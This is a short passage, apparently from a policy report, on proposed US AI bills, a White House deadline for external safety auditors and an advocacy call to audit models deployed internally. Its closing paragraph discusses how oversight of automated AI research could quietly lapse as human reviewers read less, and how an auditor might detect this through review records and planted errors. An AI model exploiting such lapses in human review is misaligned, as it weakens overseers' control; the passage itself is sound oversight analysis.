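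*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act was a discussion draft by 4 December. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see internal research. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

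Two other bills would also let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a research agent used only inside the company might not need approval. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills is law. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

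Some campaigners want the law to cover internal use explicitly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to the US Senate on 16 September to ask for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

An auditor who examines only the model could miss an unplanned handover, because reviewers may read less while the model stays the same. To detect this, she would need records of review times and rejections, and permission to plant errors in the research herself.
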